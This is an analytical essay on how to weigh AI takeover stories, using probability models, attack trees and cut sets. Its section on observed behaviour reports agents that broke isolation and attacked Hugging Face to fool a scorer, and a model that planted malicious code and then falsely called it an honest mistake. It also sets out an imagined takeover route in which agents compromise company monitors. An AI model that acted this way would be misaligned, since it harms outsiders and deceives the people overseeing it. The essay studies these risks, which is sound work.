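Another way to reach a high probability of catastrophe is to count the things that people have to get right to avoid it. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the probability of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks few courses of events end in survival, though people kept telling him that the catastrophe he expected seemed to depend on an unlikely one.

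Soares offers what he calls a toy model, with three groups of conditions. First, the world has to be in a state where someone can use AGI to make things go well. For instance, a leading organisation must know a workable strategy and have time to carry it out before a less careful rival catches up. Second, researchers have to solve alignment well enough, which means noticing every lethal problem early and doing much of the work without an AGI to study. Third, the organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

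If survival needs all of these, a single failure is enough for ruin:

P(ruin) = 1 − P(every condition holds)

With three independent and equally likely conditions, each would need a probability below about 46% for ruin to exceed 90%.

Soares admits that his conditions are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He also accepts that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks humanity doesn't look competent. He writes that during the Covid pandemic the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He therefore doubts that a warning from AI would make people act sensibly.

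Some invented numbers show how this answer works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it has a 90% chance of meeting each of three conditions. Otherwise it has a 20% chance at each. The probability of survival is then

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 8%

The average chance of meeting a condition is 27%, so treating the conditions as independent would give a survival chance of 0.27³, or about 2%. The correlation makes survival four times as likely, but the chance of ruin is still above 90%. If the chance that humanity is competent were 50%, survival would rise to about 37%. Soares's arithmetic is sound, but his figure depends heavily on one broad judgement about human competence, and the response to one pandemic is weak evidence for it.

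A commenter on Soares's post noticed that it omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares lists ways people could fail to make AI safe, but such a failure leads to ruin only if the AI can then win. A takeover story, or the general argument behind it, has to supply the missing premise.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into stages. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at a chance of about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has got through three such stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his odds at the fourth should be better than even.

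Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gave each probability on the assumption that the possibilities above it in the table had not come true.

| What might prevent catastrophe | His probability | Chance that catastrophe is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
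| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He regards even 2.6% as dire, and thinks a reader is much likelier to die this way than in a car crash.

Harms sets out Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong in such estimates. People don't revise their beliefs far enough after each stage, and they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog knew about this fallacy and denied committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument depends on.

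Harms replies that it is easy to state that assumption and then not follow it. The third row assumes that ordinary training has already failed to make the AI safe. Yet one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage is that reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour trainers want, can direct the AI's drives. Reinforcement learning is a central part of ordinary training, so he may have counted the same evidence twice.

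Harms suggests merging the two alignment rows, which together amount to a 91% chance of success. Merging them makes the claim easier to judge without changing the arithmetic. Someone who would have put the chance of success at 75% if asked directly gets a 7.2% chance of catastrophe, nearly three times the original figure.

Harms prefers to use only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might still be fine. Rearranged this way, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give about a 3% chance of catastrophe if people build it and don't shut it down. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 5% if people build it is overconfident or uninformed, so regrouping the stages doesn't settle the dispute. The two men disagree most about whether anything supports that 91%.

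The same mistake can make catastrophe look too likely. Harms imagines someone who splits surviving superintelligence into a hundred separate years, gives each year a 99% chance because that feels reasonable, and ends up with a 63% chance that everyone dies. But surviving 67 years with superintelligence would be strong evidence that the 68th had less than a 1% risk. Soares discusses correlation because he expected people to accuse him of overstating the risk this way.

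Harms comes close to it himself when he attacks the 60% chance of a shutdown. He lists five things that would have to go right: the AI is frightening, people notice, they band together, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the product is about a third, so he calls 60% "insanely overconfident". But countries that had just fought a dangerous AI together and won would be unusually willing to ban it, so the probability of a ban, given the earlier steps, could be well above 80%.

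### Persuading with a forecast and defending a possibility

Another complaint about takeover stories is that they persuade people as if they were forecasts, while their authors defend them as mere possibilities. Two critiques of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nearly make this complaint.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by their AI company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and a long piece of fiction instead of evidence. They allege that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that observations could refute. When language models turned out to be mostly friendly, the two said that this had always been compatible with their view. Barnett and colleagues compare the claim that a friendly AI may be hiding other motives to the suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to work wants to poison the office, which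 is logically possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

The LessWrong user S.K. answered the essay almost line by line. He points out that the Sable chapters explore how an AI might win, and that an AI could choose a different strategy. He also argues that no current model could take over or survive without people, so it is unsurprising that none has tried.

That is a reasonable reply to the cookie example. People trust colleagues because they have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned them and didn't, but nobody has such experience with AIs that could take over. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has hostile goals, that a hostile model would behave well in today's tests 90% of the time, and that a harmless one would do so 99% of the time. If the model behaves well in those tests, the chance that it is hostile falls only from 20% to about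 18.5%.

This answer has a weakness, though, because Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by current models, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence for their theory. If that is evidence for the theory, good behaviour must count against it at least slightly, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask how much.

Piper grants that the authors "go to pains" to explain that they aren't predicting this particular scenario, and she agrees that a true superintelligence could probably kill everyone. But in The Argument she objects that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", because it depends on two assumptions that its authors barely defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions without also giving it long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. After reading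 the book, she was still unsure whether people could shape an AI's wants.

In a reply to Bentham's Bulldog about long-term goals, Harms argues that the world is not heading for a future of aloof oracles, since chatbots act increasingly independently. Piper largely agrees that companies are trying to build independent agents, but she doubts that they will reach a general superintelligence.

The original charge would fit an author who used a story to raise people's estimates of the risk and then, when someone attacked a step, claimed to have shown only that catastrophe was possible. It does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who said in advance that they were not predicting the story's path and who openly defend its ending as a prediction on other grounds. That prediction is still open to criticism.

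If a critic says that terrorists would use AI to kill everyone before it could rebel, Harms is inclined to answer that the book's title would still be true. He asks himself whether this is a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easier claim when their bold one is attacked. He concedes that it comes close, but defends it because either danger would support the book's call to stop. That may be enough to support the policy, but it doesn't show that an AI would take over.

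### What observed behaviour adds

A story gives little evidence about whether an AI would want to act against people, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as cheating to get a reward. Two incidents in July 2026 set larger precedents than those available to them.

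In one incident, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group cheat. Some even gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. The report also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

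The incident shows that current agents sometimes break rules, harm outsiders and cooperate on a large scale when this helps them score well. Karnofsky had to assume that AIs would coordinate against people "for some weird reason", whereas hundreds of agents in this incident coordinated over a test. But the investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to rule or kill anyone. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training.

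There are also reasons for caution about the headline proportions. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, but most of the agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board. The investigators also relied on an AI model to read most of the records, and that model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack.

One of them, Ajeya Cotra, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and compromising the systems meant to catch it. They would then recruit newer models and gain control of the company as it gave them more work, when governments and armies already depended on its systems. This is another takeover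 story, and being halfway along its route doesn't imply a 50% chance of reaching the end, because the only difficult step may still be ahead. One commenter on her post suggested a simpler description, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that hiding information helped.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month while testing models' hacking skills. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, all unsuccessful and with no known harm. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when someone objected, the model denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new version of the attack, claiming to have fixed an honest mistake. The model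 had reasoned that the website was probably real, but it seems to have thought the developers were part of the test.

Whether the model thought its target was real matters for judging its inclinations, because an agent that attacks what it believes to be a fictional target may not be willing to hurt anyone. When AISI posted about the incident, its analysis so far was mixed, and it could not yet say for certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI had also switched off safeguards and set the model a hacking task, so the incident can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, or whether it would ever seek power for itself.

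A reader could use this evidence to revise one factor in the product. If the two incidents raised from 30% to 45% the reader's probability that a superintelligent AI would want something that leads to takeover, the earlier total of 11% would rise to about 17%. The incidents might also frighten people into tighter controls, which would lower the probability that the AI gets the chance. Bentham's Bulldog relies on that kind of reaction for his 60%. But when Harms asked him what the smallest sufficient warning would be, he suggested an AI's first murder or a long-running criminal enterprise, and neither incident was that serious.

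## How to update when one step of a story fails

Evidence about what AIs want bears on only one factor in the probability of a takeover. Critics of takeover stories mostly dispute a different factor, whether any route to takeover would work. They usually do this by calling one of the steps implausible, which can mean several things.

Imagine a story in which a burglar tunnels from a bakery into the bank next door over a long weekend and steals the gold. Each objection below is a reason to call the story implausible, but some weaken the claim that somebody could rob the bank much more than others.

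| Objection | Kind of failure | Effect on the existence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Burglars hardly ever start from a bakery | Unlikely, as any exact detail is | None |
| Nobody can carry four tonnes of gold | Physically impossible | The plan fails for every burglar, at any time |
| The tunnel would take a month | Too slow | The plan fails over a weekend but might work over a summer |
| This burglar can't dig a tunnel | Beyond this agent | The plan fails for him but might work for a mining engineer |
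| The night guard would hear the digging | Blocked by defenders | The plan fails for as long as a guard is there and awake |

The objection about the bakery is a good objection to a forecast. If one tunnel robbery in fifty starts from a bakery, this robbery is at most a fiftieth as likely as tunnel robbery in general. But the existence claim requires only one way in, and a tunnel from a bakery would establish it as well as a tunnel from a launderette.

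An impossible step weakens the case for AI takeover more than other kinds of failure do, because it also rules out every other plan that includes that step. Even then, an AI might achieve the step's purpose another way.

The remaining failures depend on circumstances. If an AI needs two years for something it does in a week in the story, the claim can survive in the form "within two years", provided the rest of the plot, including any secrecy, can last that long. If a step needs more skill than the AI in the story has, the claim may still be true of a later AI. A blocked step also stays blocked only while defenders keep blocking it. Stone (2022), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, lists a flaw in the browser software WebKit that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally brought back in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

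Often a critic shows only that a step is doubtful. The story is then no longer a proof, but the probability that some route works falls less than it would if the step had been shown to fail. How far it falls depends largely on whether the other routes need the same step.

### Three routes with a step in common

Suppose a reader knows of three routes to a takeover. All of them need one shared step, such as keeping the plan secret until people can no longer stop it, and the reader thinks this step has a 0.6 chance of working. Each route also has a private step that no other route uses, such as its own way of managing without human workers, and each private step has a 0.5 chance of working. The four steps are independent.

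At least one private step works unless all three fail, so the chance that some route works is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525

If a critic shows that one private step can't work, two are left:

0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

If the shared step can't work, all three routes fail and the chance is 0.

Sometimes a reader learns that a route fails without learning why. For example, experts might play out the whole plan in a realistic exercise and report only that it didn't work. Either step could be to blame, so the reader has to work out how much suspicion falls on the shared one:

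1. The route works with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it fails with probability 0.7.
2. The chance that the shared step works and this route's private step fails is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
3. Given that the route failed, the chance that the shared step works is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. It was 0.6 before.
4. The chance that at least one of the other two private steps works is still 0.75, so the chance that some route works is 0.43 × 0.75, or about 0.32.

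If three routes instead have nothing in common, and each has the same 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. If one of them fails, for whatever reason, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

| What the reader learns | Chance that some route works, with a shared step | Chance with independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.525 | 0.657 |
| One private step fails | 0.45 | 0.51 |
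| One route fails, nobody knows why | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Two routes fail, nobody knows why | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| The shared step fails | 0 | (there is none) |

A vague report that a story fails does more damage than an exact diagnosis, because the diagnosis shows that the shared step was not at fault. An author whose plot fails therefore does better to find out why than to change the subject.

Doubt about a step works the same way, but with a smaller effect. Lowering the probability of one private step from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the total from 0.525 to 0.48, while halving the probability of the shared step to 0.3 halves the total.

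A reader who overlooks the shared step will think the case for a takeover is stronger and harder to weaken than it is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler risk models often make this kind of mistake by treating events as independent or nearly so and missing how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones.

### Patching one exploit or removing what attacks share

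Computer defenders have long seen attackers replace a failed step. For the first half of 2022, Stone counted 18 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before developers have a fix. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used the year before. In two cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, developers had blocked the demonstration attack's path but left the underlying fault, so attackers reached it by another path.

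Stone wants developers to find the root cause of each flaw and then search for similar ones, so that attackers have to start from scratch. A critic of a takeover story has a similar choice between refuting one step and also checking its variants. Refuting only the exact step in the plot is like blocking only the demonstrated attack, because the refutation may be correct and still leave the AI with a close variant.

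Sometimes defenders can remove a whole class of flaws. Many attacks rely on memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. Google's Android team has tried to prevent these bugs in new code, largely by writing it in Rust, a programming language that rules most of them out. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Their share can fall because other bugs became more common, so the figure alone doesn't measure how much safer Android is. More than 80% of the vulnerabilities were of other kinds, so eliminating memory-safety bugs would stop the attacks that depend on them but not every attack on a phone.

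Attacks may have no common requirement that defenders can remove. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that programs never perfectly specify what people want from them. He also argues that nobody can verify all modern software, because it is spread across organisations that don't show each other their code. He thinks cyberattacks would continue even if somebody did fix every bug.

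### Attack trees and minimal cut sets

Drawing the plans in one diagram helps show which steps they share. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to do this. The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the different ways of reaching it underneath, and each of these may have subgoals of its own. In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Schneier joins these alternatives with OR. He uses AND for steps that are all required. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker has to listen to the owner's conversation AND get the owner to say it.

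The analyst then marks each of the lowest entries possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR entry is possible if anything beneath it is possible, and an AND entry only if everything beneath it is. In Schneier's example, two attacks are possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, so proving that nobody could pick the lock would not make the safe secure.

The model with three routes makes a small tree. At the top, the shared step AND any one of the three private steps must work. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that reaches the goal but would not do so with any step left out. Its own example, about stealing money from a vault, has two minimal attacks with a step in common. Call the shared step *S* and the private steps *A*, *B* and *C*. The model then has three minimal attacks:

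{*S*, *A*}, {*S*, *B*}, {*S*, *C*}

A critic wants to know the smallest sets of steps whose failure would stop all of these. Engineers call these minimal cut sets and look for them in fault trees, which show how failed parts can bring down a whole system. According to *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024), bodies including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require this kind of analysis.

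To find the cut sets, take at least one step from every minimal attack and drop any step that isn't needed. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, use the same rule to work out the least that a security protocol has to trust. In the model, *S* alone is enough, because it belongs to all three attacks. Without *S*, the critic has to take *A*, *B* and *C*. So there are two minimal cut sets:

{*S*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*}

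The set {*S*, *A*} would also stop everything, but it isn't minimal, because *S* is enough alone. Three refutations don't stop the plan if two are of *A*, one is of *B* and none is of *S*.

The cut sets also give a check on the earlier arithmetic. The plan fails if *S* fails, which has a probability of 0.4, or if *A*, *B* and *C* all fail, which has a probability of 0.125. Both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, so the chance of failure is 0.4 + 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.475, and the chance of success is 0.525.

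What counts as a cut set depends on what counts as the failure. Here the system is the AI's plan, and a cut set breaks the plan. A safety engineer might instead draw a fault tree with the takeover as the failure, and would then call {*S*, *A*} a cut set because those two events are enough to cause it. Both uses are mathematically valid. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) explains that the sets that break a system are the sets that make its dual, or mirror image, work.

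Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew a tree of this kind for AI. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) list six conditions that must all hold:

- an AI that improves itself can become a superintelligence;
- somebody builds such an AI;
- people fail to contain it;
- people fail to give it safe goals;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
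- nothing deters it from acting on them.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the catastrophe in their model doesn't happen, so each is a cut set by itself. But they deliberately limited the model to AIs that repeatedly improve themselves. Karnofsky's army of copies and Ricón's fast but fixed AI could cause a catastrophe without meeting the first condition, so a step that every route in a tree shares may not be needed in routes the tree leaves out.

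The RAND study found four capabilities that all of its extinction scenarios needed, so each is a cut set in the same way. In his Scientific American article, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. Each measure makes one of his three scenarios harder, so together they resemble the cut set {*A*, *B*, *C*}. He also recommends research on AI safety, which could act on something all the scenarios need, such as the AI's objective. The three separate measures would help even if no AI ever attacked anyone, but they would do less against a fourth method that he and his colleagues didn't consider.

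Schneier admits that an analyst may forget an attack, and suggests passing the tree to other people to add to. The problem is worse for AI. Jackson and colleagues write that methods like fault trees suit nuclear power and aerospace because engineers there can specify most failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. A reader can allow for this by adding a branch for unknown routes. If there is a 20% chance that some unlisted route works without *S*, the starting probability rises from 0.525 to 1 − 0.475 × 0.8 = 0.62. When *S* fails, it falls to 0.2 instead of 0. Whoever adds the branch has to justify the probability they give it.

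### What an error implies about the author

A failed step is also evidence about the judgement of whoever thought it would work. Imagine that authors come in two kinds. The better judges are wrong about 10% of the steps they put in a story, and the worse judges are wrong about 50%. A reader who can't tell which kind wrote a story gives even odds. The reader then checks one step, chosen at random, and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author is a better judge is now

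(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 17%

This affects the steps that the reader hasn't checked. Before the error came to light, the reader expected 30% of them to fail, halfway between the two error rates. The reader now expects about 43% to fail, so the share expected to work has dropped by roughly a fifth, from 70% to 57%. If the reader had taken the model's numbers entirely on the author's word, the remaining ones should also drop by about a fifth, from 0.6 to 0.48 and from 0.5 to 0.4. That lowers the chance that some route works from 0.45 to roughly 0.31, a drop about twice as large as the 0.075 from losing the private step itself. A reader who had checked the other steps independently would have no reason to lower those numbers.

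People do adjust their trust in this direction. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims from various sources, such as a nurse who recommends valium for a severe cough. Participants thought a source less reliable after an unexpected claim, and a source's reliability affected how much its claims changed their beliefs. The paper also compares two models of an unreliable source. In the first, its claims are no more informative than a coin toss. In the second, a source can be so unreliable that its claims are evidence for the opposite. A story's author who turns out to be a worse judge is closer to the first model, so the author's confidence in the remaining steps would be a poor reason to believe them, but not a reason to think them false.

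The 17% also depends on the reader having picked the step at random, whereas critics look for the weakest one. In a story with ten steps, a better judge makes at least one mistake 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a worse judge almost always does. If a critic searches the whole story and reports only that something in it is wrong, the chance that the author is a better judge falls from 50% to about 39%. If the critic reports that exactly one of the ten steps failed, the chance rises to about 98%, because a better judge makes one mistake in ten steps on average.

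Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, ran into this problem after he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in 2022. The post listed predictions of Yudkowsky's that had turned out badly, as a reason to give his estimates of AI risk less weight. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had used the first ones that came to mind, and he thought it very plausible that they were a biased sample. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic replied that people who break new ground will inevitably have a mixed track record, and that counting errors favours those who never say anything bold.

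In his reply, Garfinkel separated whether someone is an unusually original thinker from whether to adopt that person's probabilities. A similar distinction applies to takeover stories. An author with a poor record can still prove an existence claim, because the proof requires only one working plan, which other people can check. A forecast usually gives them much less to check in advance, so the author's record matters more.

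### The strongest case or the easiest to tell

The reason an author chose a story affects how much its failure should count. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* shows why with a coin that is equally likely to land heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, because each head doubles them. If the speaker is reporting every head, the same report means that the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

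Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people reason like this. A contestant saw five sticks that were hidden from a judge, and showed the judge one to convince them that the sticks were long on average, or short in some rounds. Of the 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show the most persuasive stick first. When these participants played the judge and saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's side, they moved towards the opposite side, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. They seem to have reasoned that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. The other participants stayed at 50.

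A takeover story describes one of several possible routes to takeover, so how much its failure should lower a reader's estimate depends on why the author chose it. Suppose an author knows three independent routes and describes one that a reader gives a 0.3 chance of working. If the author chose it because it was easy to tell, the other two may be about as likely. With all three at 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 0.657, and it falls to 0.51 when the described route fails, a drop of less than a quarter. If the author chose it because it was the strongest, the others must be weaker. If they have a 0.1 chance each, the total falls from 1 − 0.7 × 0.9², or about 0.43, to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, a drop of more than half.

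Yudkowsky and Soares chose the setup of their Sable story partly because it was easier to write, and the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the plot "arbitrarily follows one route among many". If so, refuting one step should weaken their case only a little. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plot is closer to a strongest case because it includes detailed physical analysis, so a failure there should count for more. Such a failure should also surprise readers less than Yudkowsky's confidence would suggest, because the option that looks strongest tends to be overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

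An author's explanation of why they chose a story is most credible when they give it before anyone finds a fault. Afterwards, every author has a motive to say that they held back better plans. But readers can overuse this point, and Yudkowsky's essay warns against dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. A reader who already knows the best arguments on both sides learns little from how one of them was chosen, and still has to answer it.

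### Whether an existence claim can lose

If an author replaces every step that critics refute, the claim can seem impossible to refute, and critics have made a similar complaint about the wider case for AI doom. This is partly because an existence claim says only that some plan would work, so refuting one plan leaves the others unrefuted.

The claim can still lose outright if critics block a whole cut set and nobody can name a route around it. It can also lose gradually, even when the author never runs out of repairs. Take the shared step from the model, with its 0.6 chance, and imagine an endless supply of routes, each with its own private step that has an even chance of working. With so many routes, some private step is bound to work, so the chance that some route works is simply the chance that the shared step does. After *k* routes have failed for unknown reasons, that chance is

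(0.6 × 0.5ᵏ) / (0.6 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.4)

The chance that the plans' shared step works is about 43% after one plan fails, 16% after three and 4% after five. The author could propose a sixth plan, but by then a reader should be fairly sure that something blocks them all. If critics trace each failure to a step unique to that plan, those failures aren't evidence against the shared step. Even so, after ten such steps have failed in a row, a reader should give the eleventh less than an even chance of working.

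Replacing a failed step also tends to leave the attacker with a worse plan. In one version of Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes threats, at $60,000. A thief can still attack the safe, but needs three times as much money. An author who replaces a step should likewise say how much time, skill or risk of discovery the substitute involves.

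A fair repair is one that the author could have offered without knowing which step critics would attack. Some conditions follow from that:

- The author says in advance what each step is for and what else could serve the purpose. An attack tree does this automatically, because each subgoal has its alternatives written beneath it.
- The substitute meets the same standard of detail as the step it replaces. "It would find another way" is the general argument again, and needs its own defence.
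- The AI stays the same. If the repair needs a cleverer AI or five more years, the author has changed the existence claim and should say so.
- Somebody checks that the substitute fits with the remaining steps.
- The failed step stays on the record, and lowers the estimate even if the repair succeeds on paper.
- The author names the shared steps, so that critics know what would defeat the claim and not merely the plot.

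Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter partly meets the first condition. It explains that nanotechnology's role is to give the AI a fast way to act on the physical world at large scale, but it gives each substitute only a sentence. Sable's several ways of stealing its own model file come closer to meeting the condition, because they are in the story before any critic objects.

Critics should also say which kind of implausibility they mean, and whether their objection applies to every way of achieving the step's purpose or only to the method in the story. Someone who shows that a tunnel into a vault would take a month to dig shouldn't conclude that the robbery is impossible, because the robbers might get in another way.

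### When a step turns out to work

The same rules apply when a disputed step proves feasible. In the model, if one private step certainly works, success depends only on the shared step, so the chance that some route works rises from 0.525 to 0.6. If the shared step certainly works, the chance rises to 0.875, and it reaches 1 only if a private step certainly works too.

These gains have to balance the earlier losses. Before anyone tests a step, the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the reader's present estimate:

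- private step: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525
- shared step: 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.525

An author therefore can't treat a step as just an illustration when it fails and as strong confirmation when it works. If the failure of a private step would lower the estimate by only 0.075, its success can raise it by only 0.075. Likewise, a critic who said that a takeover was impossible because a certain step was impossible should revise that view substantially when somebody performs the step, and not simply move on to the next objection.

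The author's reputation recovers more slowly than it falls. With the two kinds of judge from before, a randomly chosen step that works raises the chance that the author is the better judge from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, whereas a failure lowers it to 17%. It takes three successes to make up for one failure, because even the worse judge is right half the time, which makes a success weaker evidence than a failure.

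A demonstration can also show less than it seems to. If a well-equipped laboratory carries out a step in public, the AI in the story may still be unable to do it in secret. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face made it easier to believe that AIs can coordinate in large numbers, as every story with an army of copies requires. But a takeover story may require them to cooperate for years against people who now know what to look for.

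## Protein design and nanotechnology: two disputed steps examined

Yudkowsky told much the same story in 2008 and in 2022. An AI designs some proteins, gets a company to make them and a person to combine them, and uses the result to build tiny machines that build better ones. Critics have long disputed two of these steps. Protein design has since made more progress than they expected, while the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind has barely begun.

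### Why protein folding looked impossible

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The protein folding problem is to predict this shape from the order of the amino acids, and brute force can't solve it. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a billion billion shapes a second would need more than 10²² years to try them all.

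In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers". He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The title of a blog post from the week of the announcement, *AI Mostly Solves Protein Folding* (2020), reflects the general reaction.

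AlphaFold 2, a specialised program nowhere near a superintelligence, did what the critics doubted a superintelligence could do. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades, and DeepMind trained it in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. A good approximation was enough, although the critics had assumed that a solver would need to search all the possibilities or calculate the physics exactly.

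A later version of the objection comes from the theory of computation. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* points out that protein folding is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case and stays fast as the chains get longer. The proteins in living things fold quickly, but evolution selected them over billions of years, so they are weak evidence about proteins in general.

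That is correct, but a designer doesn't need a method that works for every protein. Someone who sets a crossword starts from words that fit, and needn't be able to solve every other crossword. An AI could likewise keep to proteins whose shapes it can predict. The hardness result doesn't show that no such protein could do the job, so it doesn't rule out this step.

### What AI can design in 2026

In the 2008 story, the AI has to design proteins that play particular roles together in a complex chemical process, which takes more than prediction. *Contra EY*, a blog post that appeared about a week after Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, lists some limits of AlphaFold 2. The program gave one stable shape for each protein, although many proteins change shape with their surroundings, and it left out the metals and other small molecules that proteins attach to. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, from 2024, can include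 many of those molecules, but it is still mainly a tool for predicting structures rather than inventing proteins.

General-purpose AI models can now do some of the work of designing proteins. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reported evidence that the designed proteins bound to all five targets tested, meaning they stuck to them as an antibody sticks to a virus. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the counts. GPT-6.2 designed the new proteins' three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) had reported similar work with two Claude models, which succeeded against 14 of 15 targets.

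| Task | Designs tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: new small proteins for five targets | 322 | 10.9% |
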